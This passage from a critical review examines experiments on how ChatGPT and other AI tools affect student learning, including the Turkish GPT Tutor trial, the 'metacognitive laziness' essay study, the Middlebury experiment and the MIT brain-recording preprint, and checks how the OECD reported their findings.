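Students might use a more accurate chatbot differently, though. Beginners might learn from its solutions as they do from worked examples, but students who trust a chatbot have less reason to check its answers.

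Comparisons of older models provide only indirect evidence. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 review that pools many studies, found no significant difference in learning between studies that used ChatGPT-3.5 and those that used ChatGPT-4. The review suggests that most tasks were easy enough for either model, but in the Turkish trial GPT-4 failed about half the time. A better test would give one group a chatbot that has the correct solutions and no instruction to withhold them, and compare that group with students using GPT Tutor and students practising from books.

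### What students believed they had learned

After each exam, students answered a short survey about the session. GPT Base users did not think they had learned less or done worse than the control group did. GPT Tutor users thought they had done significantly better in the exam, although they had not, and rated the practice as more useful.

Students also said how much of their exam time they would give up to have the chatbot's help. GPT Base users offered 2.2 minutes more than the control group, and GPT Tutor users 3.7 minutes more. These offers are reasonable for students who want higher grades, since the chatbots did raise grades while students had them, but they are little evidence of learning.

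Smooth practice misled students about what they could do later, just as it misled the rereaders in Roediger and Karpicke's experiment. Students who are falling behind may therefore not notice.

### Checking the OECD's account

In chapter 1 of the OECD report, Vincent-Lancrin and Vidal correctly report the main result, that GPT Base users scored lower in the exam than students who had practised alone, while GPT Tutor users scored about the same as those students. The note under their chart also applies the 17% figure only to GPT Base.

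Cormann's editorial omits this limit. A school that thought the 17% figure applied to both chatbots, as Atagün did, might reject one like GPT Tutor because of a loss that the trial found only with the other. Cormann also writes that AI can undermine learning unless its designers build it to support skills. Readers could wrongly conclude from this that GPT Tutor improved learning, but it only prevented the loss and brought no gain over a textbook.

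Chapter 1 also contains some smaller errors:

- It refers to six 90-minute sessions. Bastani and colleagues held four, and their appendix lists the problems for each. KQED, an American public broadcaster, also reported four in 2024.
- It describes the practice result as a percentage of correct answers. The researchers used grades that followed a marking scheme.
- It says that GPT Tutor users improved their skills in using AI. Their messages did change over time, but the researchers did not test such skills.

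None of these changes the finding. A heading in Vincent-Lancrin's Hong Kong slides is more misleading. The slides gave the correct exam results for the two chatbots, −17% and 0, but put the trial under "Short and longer term effects of AI". The students took the exam in the same session as the practice, so the trial did not measure longer-term effects.

### How far the result reaches

The trial is good evidence that access to GPT Base lowered students' grades in an exam soon afterwards. It assigned students at random, included a comparison group and tested everyone without AI, and it was much larger than most studies the OECD cites. It therefore supports the stronger of the two claims in the OECD's "mirage of false mastery", that practising with AI can leave students able to do less alone than classmates who practised without it. It also supports the weaker claim, because GPT Base users'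 practice grades overstated what they could do alone.

Whether this was a loss of learning depends on the definition of learning. Gašević and Yan's definition requires both retention and transfer, and Bastani and colleagues fully measured neither. Their exam came too soon to show retention, and its problems were too similar to the practice problems to show much transfer.

A later test might have shown a larger or a smaller loss. The rereaders in the memory experiments fell behind only after a delay, whereas GPT Base users were already behind on the same day. This suggests that copying an answer teaches even less than rereading, so the loss might grow. But school students have further lessons and revision, which could make up for 20 minutes of poor practice.

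The setting also limits how far the result applies. Teachers had already taught the material, so the trial shows how chatbots affect revision, not first learning. It took place in one school with many well-supported students, who knew they would take an exam that counted. The copying experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues suggest that expecting a test limits the harm, but expecting one did not fully protect these students, perhaps because their practice grades counted too. At home, where the next exam may be weeks away, students might rely on a chatbot more, but they would also have time to return to a problem after copying the answer.

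### Later versions and later trials

Bastani and colleagues revised their paper on SSRN, an online archive of working papers, on 1 April 2026. The SSRN record lists no reason for the revision and no correction. The abstract there still has the same three percentages, as does the one in the journal.

When the working paper came out, KQED pointed out that it described a single experiment and that others would have to confirm it. Since then, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) have reached a similar conclusion to the Turkish trial in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, but Contractor and Reyes (2026) found the opposite in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it, and allowed some of them to use ChatGPT. Those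 with access did better on a test without AI straight afterwards (effect size 0.28) and again about a week later (0.21).

The results may differ because students used the chatbots differently. In the American experiment, 56% of the students with access asked ChatGPT to explain concepts, and 29% asked it to draft text. Only 9% of those who used AI relied on it mainly to do the work for them. In Türkiye, most first messages to GPT Base were requests for an answer. The tasks also gave students different reasons to ask. A student who has to write an essay on gene editing and then take a test needs to know what gene editing is, but it's possible to write down the answer to a maths problem without understanding it.

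More recent trials have compared different designs of AI tutor. Contractor and Reyes describe one by Chung and colleagues in a high school programming course, which compared a tutor that adapts the order and difficulty of problems to each student with one that uses a fixed order. In a 12-week trial by Poulidis and colleagues, people learning chess used either AI that gave tips only at key moments or a version that also gave help whenever they asked. This second trial is directly relevant to the Turkish result, because GPT Base users could get an answer as soon as they wanted one.

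## Experiments on essays and research tasks: better texts, and mixed results on knowledge

Apart from the essay study with brain recordings, three of the studies behind the OECD's warning concern students who used ChatGPT to revise an essay or research a question. Researchers also tested the students' knowledge afterwards in only one of these three, and they found no significant difference. In the American experiment by Contractor and Reyes, students with access to ChatGPT learned more than those without it.

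### An hour to improve an essay

*Beware of Metacognitive Laziness* (Fan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) reports on 117 university students who came to a laboratory in the summer of 2023 to write an essay in English, their second language. The students were Chinese, according to The Hechinger Report, an American education news site.

For the first two hours, everyone worked without AI. The students read texts about AI, about scaffolding and about adapting lessons to different pupils, and then wrote 200 to 400 words on what education might look like in 2035. They then had an hour to revise, and chance decided what help they got:

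- 27 students had no extra help.
- 35 could ask ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4.
- 25 could chat online with a human expert, who taught academic writing.
- 30 had a checklist tool that commented on spelling, style, originality and structure.

These group sizes come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives 30 students without help and 27 with the checklist, but the published margins of error fit the appendix's numbers.

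The researchers gave ChatGPT the reading texts, the scoring guide and the student's essay in advance. They instructed it to advise students rather than write for them, but some students still copied its example sentences into their essays. The checklist tool also used GPT-4 for some of its comments.

| Average result | No help | ChatGPT | Human expert | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay before revision (out of 25) | 14.7 | 13.5 | 14.9 | 14.4 |
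| Essay after revision (out of 25) | 16.3 | 17.1 | 16.4 | 15.8 |
| Improvement in essay score | 1.6 | 3.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Knowledge test before (%) | 48.9 | 47.9 | 53.3 | 45.9 |
| Knowledge test after (%) | 68.8 | 67.1 | 66.1 | 61.9 |
| Transfer test (%) | 78.5 | 78.2 | 77.1 | 77.7 |
| Interest and enjoyment (1 to 5) | 3.3 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

ChatGPT users improved their essays by about two points more than each of the other groups, and these differences are statistically significant. But the ChatGPT users also started with the lowest scores, and their final essays scored only 0.8 points higher on average than those of students without help. Based on the published standard deviations, this difference has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so it could be due to chance.

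Students who happen to start low tend to improve more even without help, so the improvement scores probably overstate ChatGPT's effect, while the final scores probably understate it because they don't account for the lower start. Adjusting the final scores for the starting scores would be fairer than either comparison. ChatGPT probably helped these students write better essays, but the evidence is weaker than the OECD suggests.

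Knowledge scores rose by roughly 14 to 20 percentage points in all four groups. Fan and colleagues found no significant difference between these gains, which means that ChatGPT users learned about as much as the others.

### What the two tests could pick up

The knowledge test had ten questions on AI in education. Students took it before the task and again within a day of finishing. All students worked in the same way for two of the three hours, including all the time set aside for first reading the texts, and most of what they learned probably came from those two hours. The test could therefore measure only the effect of the help during one hour of revision.

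Much of what students did in that hour had little to do with the test. One sample question was about the meaning of "artificial general intelligence", while the essay was about schools. A student could learn a good deal by spending the hour improving a paragraph on scaffolding without gaining any marks on the test.

The transfer test had ten questions on AI in healthcare. In one of them, students had to recognise that hospitals can use algorithms to diagnose diseases. The students had not taken this test beforehand, so their average of 78% may be due in large part to what they already knew.

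Fan and colleagues did not ask students to write a second essay without help. The experiment therefore cannot show whether ChatGPT users became better or worse writers, although they had practised writing.

Students who spent the hour with the human expert, an experienced writing teacher, also gained no more knowledge than the others, and their average gain was the smallest of the four groups. This is probably because an hour of help with an essay does little for scores on this kind of test, whoever gives the help, rather than because writing teachers prevent learning.

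### How researchers inferred "laziness" from clicks

Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking, for example by planning a task, keeping track of progress and judging the result. Fan and colleagues define metacognitive laziness as a dependence on AI in which learners hand over this work and connect it less well to what they are learning. They inferred whether students had planned or evaluated from what the students did on the computer, rather than by asking them.

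The software recorded page views, clicks, mouse movements and typing. The researchers used fixed rules to infer mental processes from these actions. Opening the instructions or the scoring guide usually counted as orientation, or working out what the task required. Opening the planning tool early counted as planning, and checking the timer counted as monitoring. Going from the essay to the scoring guide and back could count as evaluation.

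The counts show little sign of laziness. During revision, ChatGPT users did more orientation than students without help, with no significant difference in planning or monitoring. Evaluation rose among students with the checklist but not among those with ChatGPT or the human expert.

The rules for classifying students' actions partly explain this last result. The researchers counted going from the essay to the checklist as evaluation, but they counted any message to ChatGPT as "other". Asking ChatGPT to check a draft against the scoring guide would therefore not count as evaluation.

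The main evidence for laziness is the order of the students' actions. ChatGPT users tended to loop between ChatGPT, their writing and evaluation. Students with the human expert moved more often between writing and reading, and between orientation and evaluation. This fits the idea that ChatGPT users relied on the chatbot to tell them what to fix. But the researchers identified these differences using a 10% cut-off in the probability of moving from one process to another, not a test of statistical significance. ChatGPT users were also more likely to go from planning to reading, which looks more like purposeful study than laziness.

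Fan and colleagues acknowledge that they had no established measure of metacognitive laziness. Researchers in Hong Kong and at Monash University have since developed a questionnaire for it, according to AlphaGalileo's *Metacognitive Laziness and Artificial Intelligence*. A questionnaire can record how students describe their habits, but researchers would need a later test to find out whether those habits reduce learning.

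Other accounts claim more than the experiment showed. Yan and colleagues cite it as evidence that "frequent use" of AI can foster metacognitive laziness, but the students in the experiment used ChatGPT for one hour. They also cite it in arguing that handing over such work can reduce intrinsic motivation, the wish to do something for its own sake. Fan and colleagues found no significant difference in motivation, and ChatGPT users reported slightly more interest than students without help.

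### Who introduced the term?

Chapter 1 of the OECD report seems to link metacognitive laziness to Chen, Xiang and colleagues' (2025) study of how students seek help. Chapter 2 links it to Fan and colleagues. The OECD's blog post, *How to effectively use generative AI in education* (2026), credits only "researchers".

Fan and colleagues introduced the idea of "what we term metacognitive laziness", and Yan and colleagues credit them with it. The timing is consistent with this. In June 2024, when the help-seeking paper was still a draft, Fan's lecture slides, *Learning and Regulating with ChatGPT* (Fan, 2024), presented the idea as a finding of the essay paper, which was then under review.

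The slides also show that both papers come from the same experiment, which had 133 participants. For the help-seeking paper, Chen, Xiang and colleagues analysed 38 students who had revised their essays with either ChatGPT or the human expert. (They are not the team that ran the geometry experiments on worked solutions.) Vincent-Lancrin (2026) lists the four activities they looked for: working out what to ask, asking for help, evaluating the help and using it.

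According to Fan, students asked ChatGPT practical questions to improve their essays and felt less social pressure than with the expert. One student who worked with the expert hoped that the teacher would "never get tired and judgmental" about questions. Fan worried that students did too little evaluating and monitoring when they asked ChatGPT to do part of the work.

This concern is plausible, but the analysis does not compare what students knew later. *Asking generative artificial intelligence the right questions improves writing performance* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2025), a third paper from the experiment, also compared the questions that students put to AI and to the human tutor. As the title indicates, the outcome was writing performance, not learning.

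The papers share an experiment, so the OECD's two citations are not independent evidence. Anything unusual about these students or their task could affect both results. Both comparisons with human help depend on a single expert, and another teacher might have encouraged students to evaluate more or less. Gašević co-wrote the OECD's chapter 2, all three papers, and Yan and colleagues' commentary, so much of the support for the idea comes from one circle of researchers.

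Others have also repeated the idea with more certainty. Fan and colleagues wrote that ChatGPT may "potentially trigger" metacognitive laziness. In its blog post, the OECD says that generative AI used without a clear teaching purpose "can foster" it. On the report's web page, the OECD more cautiously calls it a risk.

### ChatGPT against a search engine

Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024) asked students to research a scientific question that matters to society and recommend what to do about it. Some used ChatGPT and others used a search engine. Yan and colleagues report that the ChatGPT users had a significantly lower mental load but gave weaker arguments and reasoning.

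One possible reason is that a search engine returns separate pages, which students must select, compare and reconcile. ChatGPT can combine the material into one answer, and students who accept that answer skip the comparison. According to cognitive load theory, the lower load could have freed working memory for thinking about the question, but the students' weaker reasoning suggests that they did not use it that way.

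The OECD's summary of the study is fair, but Stadler and colleagues did not test what students knew later, and the quality of a student's recommendation may not reflect how well they remembered the facts.

The result also differs from the OECD's main finding, because these students' work was worse on what the researchers measured. A teacher could have noticed the problem by reading the recommendations, unlike a teacher who saw only the practice grades in the Turkish trial.

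### Learning an unfamiliar topic with ChatGPT

Contractor and Reyes measured both the assisted work and what students could do later without AI. They ran their experiment at Middlebury College, a selective US college, in spring 2025. Each of the 211 students received one of three topics at random: blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing method CRISPR. Most knew little about their topic and correctly answered only 30% of the questions on a first test.

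The students sat in two computer rooms, one of which was randomly assigned access to AI for each time slot. Everyone received a short introductory text and could search the web. They had 35 minutes to do the reading and write an essay of about 500 words. Students in the AI room could also use ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, which had been given no special instructions to teach. Supervisors watched both rooms.

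All students then took a five-question test without AI or other resources. About a week later they came back for a ten-question test and a second essay on the same topic, again without help. They had not known there would be another test, and none reported studying for it.

| Outcome | Average without AI access | Difference with AI access | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| First essay, AI allowed for one group (0 to 10) | 5.5 | +0.45 | 0.34 |
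| Test straight afterwards | 56.3% | +7.2 points | 0.28 |
| Test a week later | 50.0% | +3.9 points | 0.21 |
| Essay a week later, no AI (0 to 10) | 4.5 | +0.33 | 0.24 |

The first essay measures assisted performance, and the other three outcomes measure what students could do alone. Students with AI access did better on all four. The second essay is especially useful because students had to explain and argue about the topic rather than recognise an answer in a list, and Fan and colleagues had no comparable measure.

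The two results from the second session are less certain than those from the first. Both the later test and the later essay just miss the usual standard for statistical significance, and the true difference on the test could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 8 points. Both tests were also short. The 7.2-point advantage on the five-question test and the 3.9-point advantage on the ten-question test each equal about 0.4 of a question per student.

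The first test also had a problem, because students who had been allowed AI were more likely to break the rules and look things up during it. When Contractor and Reyes excluded everyone who admitted this, the effect size fell from 0.28 to 0.15. Supervisors and students both reported that nobody broke the rules on the second test, so cheating cannot directly explain the later advantage.

These figures measure the effect of being allowed to use AI, but about 30% of the students who were allowed to use it did not. For those who used it because they were allowed to, Contractor and Reyes estimate effects of 0.41 on the first test and 0.30 on the second.

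They suggest that ChatGPT helped by explaining the material and by leaving students more time to read. Both groups spent about 33 minutes on the task, but students with AI access spent a smaller share of that time writing and a larger share reading and searching. The shift averaged less than two minutes, so the explanations probably mattered more.

Students with access to ChatGPT scored higher than those without it but rated their own knowledge about the same, so they did not seem to mistake ChatGPT's knowledge for their own. In the Turkish trial, by contrast, GPT Base users did not notice that they had done worse. At Middlebury, the students without access misjudged AI most. They guessed that it would have raised their later scores by 25.5 points, more than six times the actual effect.

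The experiment contradicts the strongest version of the OECD's claim, that handing tasks to AI without teaching guidance brings no real learning gains. These students had an ordinary chatbot and no guidance on how to learn with it. But they had to spend a fixed amount of time, and the researchers told them that learning was their main task and offered them lottery tickets for correct answers. At home, a student might use the same chatbot to finish sooner and then do something else.

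### Asking for explanations or asking for an essay

The average gain could hide differences between students who used ChatGPT as a tutor and students who had it write for them, so a research assistant read the chat records to find out. Contractor and Reyes call use as a tutor "augmentation". For example, a student might ask how CRISPR can cut DNA in the wrong place and then write the essay alone. They call having ChatGPT do the writing "automation". Here a student might paste in the essay question and ask for 500 words.

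The table compares each kind of user with all the students who had no AI access. The numbers are effect sizes.

| Outcome | Used AI as a tutor (46 students) | Did both (20 students) | Had AI write (7 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First essay, with AI | +0.09 | +0.89 | +1.50 |
| First test | +0.34 | +0.58 | +0.29 |
| Essay a week later | +0.23 | +0.25 | −0.14 |
| Test a week later | +0.24 | +0.28 | −0.24 |

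Students who had ChatGPT write for them handed in by far the best first essays, but a week later their advantage was gone, which is close to the pattern the OECD describes. Students who used it as a tutor gained almost nothing on the first essay but kept most of their advantage on the test.

This comparison is much weaker evidence than the main result because students chose how to use AI, while access to it was assigned at random. Of the seven who had ChatGPT write the essay, 71% were men, compared with 26% of those who used it as a tutor. The seven also knew more at the start, answering 43% of the first questions correctly against 27%. Someone who cares little about a topic may delegate the essay and forget the material, but would have forgotten it without ChatGPT too.

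Seven students are also too few for a reliable average. Their later test result could plausibly reflect anything from a very large loss to a medium-sized gain. The size of the group is uncertain too, because when Contractor and Reyes had a language model sort the same conversations, it put 18 students in this group.

A better test is to randomly assign how students use the same tool. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that did something like this, including the Turkish trial. In four of them, students steered towards using AI as a tutor did better on later tests than the others.

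### Do the two knowledge results conflict?

Fan and colleagues found no significant difference in knowledge between students with ChatGPT and those without help, while Contractor and Reyes found a gain. The samples were too small to conclude that ChatGPT helped in one experiment and not in the other.

Fan and colleagues measured the knowledge gains of 33 ChatGPT users and 25 students without help. The ChatGPT users gained 0.7 points less on average. The margin of error, based on the published standard deviations, is about 8 points in either direction, so the true effect could be anything from a loss of 8.5 points to a gain of 7. As an effect size, the range is roughly −0.6 to +0.5, which includes both the gain of 0.28 that Contractor and Reyes found and the loss of 0.19 in the Turkish trial.

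If ChatGPT really did raise knowledge by 0.28 standard deviations, researchers using groups this small would get a statistically significant result less than one time in five. They would need about 200 students in each group to have an 80% chance of one.

"No significant gain" therefore means only that Fan and colleagues could not distinguish the effect from zero. Evidence of no gain would require a much narrower margin of error, like the one for GPT Tutor in the Turkish exam. Fan and colleagues go too far when they say that their transfer result supports the argument against handing metacognitive work to AI, because the result is equally compatible with a gain and a loss.

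If the effects really differ, the most likely reason is when students got the chatbot. Students at Middlebury had it when they first encountered the material, and an explanation could determine whether they understood a text. Fan's students got it after two hours of reading and writing, when they had less left to learn and were trying to raise an essay score.

The tests also differed. Contractor and Reyes asked about the topic students had just studied. Fan and colleagues asked about AI in general, although the essay their students revised covered three subjects.

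Time pressure may have added to the difference. In 35 minutes, a student who gets stuck on a technical term may not reach the rest of the material, so a quick explanation helps. Fan's students had two hours to write a shorter essay and could look things up themselves.

The choice of model is harder to judge. GPT-4o in 2025 may have explained things better than GPT-4 did in 2023, and Fan's students had to ask their questions in a second language. But Fan and colleagues had also told ChatGPT to give advice instead of writing the essay. If learning depended only on such limits, their students should have been the ones who gained.

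Researchers could test which of these differences matters by giving students the same topic, model and tests, and randomly assigning them to have the chatbot while reading, while revising, at both stages or not at all. If timing is the reason, students who have it while reading should learn more than those who have it only while revising.

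## The brain-recording study of essay writing with ChatGPT

Nataliya Kosmyna of the MIT Media Lab and colleagues recorded electrical activity from people's scalps while they wrote short essays, some with ChatGPT and some without. They posted the results in June 2025 as *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a preprint (a paper released before peer review). The OECD says the study "casts neuroscientific light" on why better work with a chatbot may not bring learning, and uses it to argue that students should think for themselves before turning to AI.

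### Four essays over four months

Kosmyna and colleagues recruited 60 people aged 18 to 39 from five universities in the Boston area, including MIT and Harvard. Most were college students, but a few were already researchers. Chance decided which of three groups they joined:

- The ChatGPT group could use only ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o.
- The search group could use Google, with AI answers switched off.
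- The unaided group had a computer to type on but no internet.

In each session, participants put on a cap fitted with electrodes and chose one of three essay questions from old versions of the SAT, an American college admission test. One question was whether loyalty means unconditional support or sometimes requires criticism. Participants had 20 minutes to write, five fewer than in the SAT. A researcher then interviewed them about the essay and asked them to quote from it.

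Of the 60 people, 55 completed three sessions, and the analysis covers 54 of them, 18 per group. Sainani and Nuzzo, two statisticians who examined the preprint on their podcast Normal Curves, object to leaving out people with incomplete data. Those who drop out of one group may differ from those who drop out of another, which weakens the benefit of random assignment. The researchers do not explain in the preprint why they excluded the 55th person. Sainani and Nuzzo suspect it was to make the groups equal in size.

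Only 18 people came back for an optional fourth session, and they didn't know beforehand that they would swap conditions. Nine switched from using ChatGPT to writing unaided, and the other nine did the reverse. All of them returned to a topic they had already written about.

### What the electrodes recorded

An electroencephalogram (EEG) is a recording of the tiny voltage changes that reach the scalp when many brain cells are active together. It shows roughly which regions are active and when, but not what a person is thinking or will remember.

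Researchers also look for pairs of electrodes with related signals, for example when changes at one regularly come just before changes at the other. They call this statistical pattern connectivity. Two brain regions can show it without communicating directly, for instance if both respond to a third region.

The unaided writers had the strongest and most widespread connectivity, and the ChatGPT group had the weakest, according to Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*. This is to be expected, because a person without tools has to think of an argument and put it into words, while someone with ChatGPT may spend much of the time reading and copying.

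Weaker connectivity does not by itself show that participants learned less. Kosmyna told Scientific American that more connectivity is not necessarily good or bad. It can accompany deeper engagement, but also inefficient thinking or mental overload. To link connectivity to learning, the researchers would have had to test what participants knew later and check whether those with weaker connectivity knew less.

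The brain results are also disputed. Kosmyna and colleagues counted "significant connections", pairs of electrodes where one group's connectivity was significantly stronger than another's. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, point out that this count compares groups and does not measure how strong the connections are, so a group with fewer significant connections does not necessarily have weaker brain activity overall. They also found exceptions to the main pattern. In the beta band, a range of faster brain waves, the ChatGPT group had more significant connections than the unaided group.

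Another problem is the number of comparisons. With 32 electrodes, there are 32 × 31 = 992 directed pairs for each range of brain waves. Even if the groups did not differ, testing every pair at the usual 5% level would produce about 50 significant results on average. Kosmyna and colleagues say they applied a standard correction for multiple comparisons, but Stanković and colleagues could not tell from the preprint how consistently they did so.

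Stanković and colleagues also calculate that a study of this design would need about 159 people to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. With the more common target of 80%, the same calculation gives about 100 people, still nearly twice the number in the study.

### Checking the 12% and the 89%

According to the OECD, 12% of the ChatGPT group could quote something from their essay within an hour of writing it, compared with 89% in the other two groups. The OECD calls this ability "exact recall".

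These figures can only refer to the first session, when 15 of the 18 people in the ChatGPT group had difficulty quoting from their essay, compared with two of the 18 in each of the other groups. The 89% for the other groups is correct (16 of 18), but the figure for the ChatGPT group should be 17% (three of 18) rather than 12%, which doesn't match any whole number of people out of 18.

Kosmyna and colleagues also reported whether the quotations were correct, which is closer to exact recall. In the first session, nobody in the ChatGPT group quoted correctly, compared with 15 people in the search group and 16 in the unaided group. The OECD's 12% is therefore too high for this measure and too low for the earlier one, but neither error changes the conclusion. The difference between the groups is so large that it is very unlikely to be due to chance, even with 18 people in each.

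The OECD's omission of the later sessions matters more. By the third session, 12 of the 18 people in the ChatGPT group could quote correctly. The other groups were still ahead, since nearly everyone in them could, but the gap was much smaller than in the first session.

Participants most likely improved because they had learned what the interviewer would ask. Expecting a memory test also helped people in the picture-copying experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues. Writing more of the text themselves probably doesn't explain the improvement, because TIME reported that ChatGPT users were often copying and pasting by the end of the study.

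### Remembering a sentence and learning a subject

The experiments on generation showed that people remember words they have produced better than words they have read. Someone who pastes a paragraph from ChatGPT did not write its sentences and may barely have read them. A person who cannot quote the paragraph has not memorised it, but may still have learned about its subject. A student can read an encyclopaedia article on photosynthesis and explain the process well without being able to repeat any of its sentences.

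The search group's results support this explanation. Its members relied on an outside source but wrote their own sentences, and they could quote from their essays as often as the unaided group. If using any tool weakened memory, they should have done worse. Stanković and colleagues make a similar point against the idea that people's thinking suffers more as they hand over more of a task.

The quoting measure has other weaknesses. Sentences from ChatGPT may be more complex and so harder to remember, and the researchers say little in the preprint about how they matched spoken quotations to the essays. Stanković and colleagues argue that it would have been better to test participants' understanding than their ability to recite one sentence.

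The OECD says that the ChatGPT group was less able to summarise their essay's viewpoint, which would be better evidence about understanding, but this claim seems to have no published data behind it. According to Stanković and colleagues, the preprint reports that interviewers asked about participants' arguments but gives no results for that question.

The essay questions also gave participants little to learn. An essay on whether people should always think before they speak requires no new facts. Unlike Contractor and Reyes, the researchers did not test participants' knowledge.

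### Ownership, similarity and grades

Almost everyone in the unaided group said that their essay was fully their own. In the ChatGPT group, some people claimed the whole essay, some claimed part of it and a few claimed none. Stanković and colleagues note that these answers may be accurate. A person who copied half of an essay and says "half of this is mine" is correct, and the answer does not show any loss of confidence or ability.

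Essays in the ChatGPT group also resembled one another more than those in the other groups. This could matter to a teacher who wants original arguments, but it doesn't show what the writers learned. Some of the detailed comparisons are also weak because participants could choose their topics, so some topics had only two to four essays per group.

Human teachers and an AI system graded the essays. The OECD says those written with ChatGPT were "well rated", but the teachers called some of them "soulless". The preprint says that ChatGPT users "consistently underperformed at neural, linguistic, and behavioral levels". Stanković and colleagues ask for a more systematic comparison of grades to establish whether ChatGPT made the essays better, worse or just different. The study is a poor example of the OECD's main finding because it does not clearly show that AI improved the students' work and did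 not measure learning.

### Does thinking first preserve recall?

The OECD says that in the fourth session, people who wrote alone first and then used ChatGPT kept higher brain activation and recall, while those who did the reverse had low levels of both. From this it draws its most practical conclusion, that "initial cognitive activation is crucial" before students use generative AI.

This inference rests on two groups of nine people, so one person's result can change a group's percentage by 11 points. The OECD doesn't report the size of the groups or how many people returned. The participants had volunteered to come back, so the groups were no longer random. The nine who returned from the ChatGPT group might have been keener or weaker writers than the nine from the unaided group.

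The larger problem is that the two groups differed in two ways at once:

| First three essays | Fourth essay unaided | Fourth essay with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | Nobody | 9 people |
| With ChatGPT | 9 people | Nobody |

To measure the effect of past ChatGPT use, researchers need to compare groups that wrote the earlier essays differently but the fourth in the same way, and the fourth session had no such groups. Kosmyna and colleagues could compare the newly unaided writers with the original unaided group, and found that the new group's connectivity rose but did not reach the original group's level. But the original group had practised writing without help in several sessions, while the new group was doing it for the first time in the study. This difference in practice could explain the result even if ChatGPT did no lasting harm.

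The comparison is even less certain because participants were returning to topics they had already written about. Adam Green, a neuroscientist at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that rewriting an essay may draw on different mental resources from writing about something new. Returning to a topic could also affect recall, since someone who had already written about loyalty without help might later quote a favourite phrase from that first essay, even if ChatGPT wrote much of the second.

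According to Stanković and colleagues, the preprint also contradicts itself on recall. Its results section reports that people who moved from ChatGPT to unaided writing quoted more correctly than those who moved the other way, but its discussion reports the opposite. The OECD's inference agrees only with the discussion. If the discussion is right, the result deserves further research, because people who had just written their own sentences should have remembered them more easily. Until the researchers resolve the contradiction, the fourth session cannot support a claim about recall in either direction.

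The brain results for the other group are also puzzling, because connectivity rose when people who had written unaided began using ChatGPT. Green said this was the opposite of what one might expect. Kosmyna suggested that the timing of AI use might be important. That hypothesis is reasonable, but it is more cautious than the OECD's description of timing as "crucial".

Even a reliable result would not quite support the OECD's advice. The people who "thought first" had written three whole essays without AI over a period of months, but a student following the advice might only make notes for ten minutes before opening a chatbot. Many students may already do something like this. In *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior* (2026), six of the eight participants with unlimited access to a chatbot began their essay by themselves. Researchers could test the advice directly by randomly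 assigning students to use ChatGPT either from the start or after ten minutes of their own work, then testing all of them without it a week later.

### The authors' cautions and the state of the evidence

The preprint's subtitle refers to an "accumulation of cognitive debt", the idea that using AI saves people effort now but weakens their thinking later. Only the fourth session could show such a delayed effect. Some headlines claimed much more, and Fox News said that ChatGPT "could be silently rewiring your brain".

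Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025) objected to this kind of coverage in *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"* and asked people not to describe the findings with words such as "dumb", "harm" or "brain damage". Kosmyna told Scientific American that the study cannot show whether habitual chatbot use changes how people think in the long term. A host of the podcast *Change, Technically* said that the question matters but that the paper does not answer it.

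Careless charts make the preprint harder to trust. Sainani and Nuzzo found one that seems to show about 63 people with high school diplomas in a study of 54. Another shows results from the fourth session for five groups, although only two seem to have taken part. They acknowledge that sloppy charts do not prove the underlying data are wrong, and that a preprint gives researchers a chance to correct such mistakes.

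Kosmyna and Hauptmann wrote in 2025 that peer review had begun and could take up to two years. *PAUSE*, a September 2026 paper about a tool that helps people reflect on their use of AI, still described the study as a preprint. Stanković and colleagues cite no replication of the study. They recommend that future studies recruit more people, allow more time for writing and include groups that keep the same tool when they return to a familiar topic.

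## Experiments on skills after AI help is withdrawn: peer feedback, programming and problem solving

Only nine people in the brain-recording study switched from ChatGPT to writing alone, too few to show what happens when people lose a tool they have been using. Other researchers have studied this using tasks that involve feedback on classmates' work, Python programming, fractions and reading. The OECD cites the experiments on peer feedback and Python. Two more came out in 2026, too late for its report.

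### Peer feedback when the prompts stop

In 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released, students in ten courses used a platform called RiPPLE to write study materials and review one another's work. Software checked each review and prompted the student to improve it if it was too general or lacked detail. In *Impact of AI assistance on student agency*, Darvishi, Khosravi and colleagues (2024) examined whether students kept writing good reviews when the prompts stopped.

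For four weeks, everyone received prompts. For the next four, chance decided which kind of support each of the 1,625 students had:

- AI prompts, as before
- no support
- a checklist for monitoring their own work
- both the prompts and the checklist

According to PsyPost's *Students tend to rely on AI rather than learn from it*, students submitted 11,243 reviews in the second four weeks. Those without support wrote much poorer reviews than those who still had prompts. Their reviews were shorter, less relevant to the material, more similar to their own earlier comments and more likely to need revision. Neither PsyPost nor the study's abstract gives the size of the drop.

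Several of these measures favour the group with prompts because they resemble what the software checked. For example, the software compared each review with the student's previous comments, so students who followed its prompts would repeat themselves less. The number of classmates who liked a review is a more independent measure. PsyPost lists it among the researchers' indicators, but not among those on which the unsupported group did worse.

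In chapter 2 of its report, the OECD cites the trial alongside two ChatGPT experiments as evidence of overreliance on AI. The students in this trial did not use a chatbot, though readers will probably assume they did because the chapter is about generative AI. The software assessed reviews rather than writing them. It used rules to detect whether a review contained suggestions, compared texts for similarity of meaning, and looked for overlap with earlier comments.

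Students therefore could not copy a better review from the software. They could rely on it only to flag weak reviews, and had to make every improvement themselves. The trial is evidence about people who rely on a tool to check their work, and only indirect evidence about chatbots that do the work for them.

### Lost skill, missing skill or less effort?

Darvishi and colleagues conclude that students tended to rely on the AI rather than learn from it. But the trial compared only students who had prompts with students who had lost them, so it can't show whether students learned anything. That would have required knowing how well they reviewed before they had prompts, or including a group that never had any. For example, the results would fit reviews that averaged 50 points before the prompts, 70 with them and 55 after they stopped, which would mean students had learned a little. They would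 also fit a final average of 45, in which case the prompts might have done harm.

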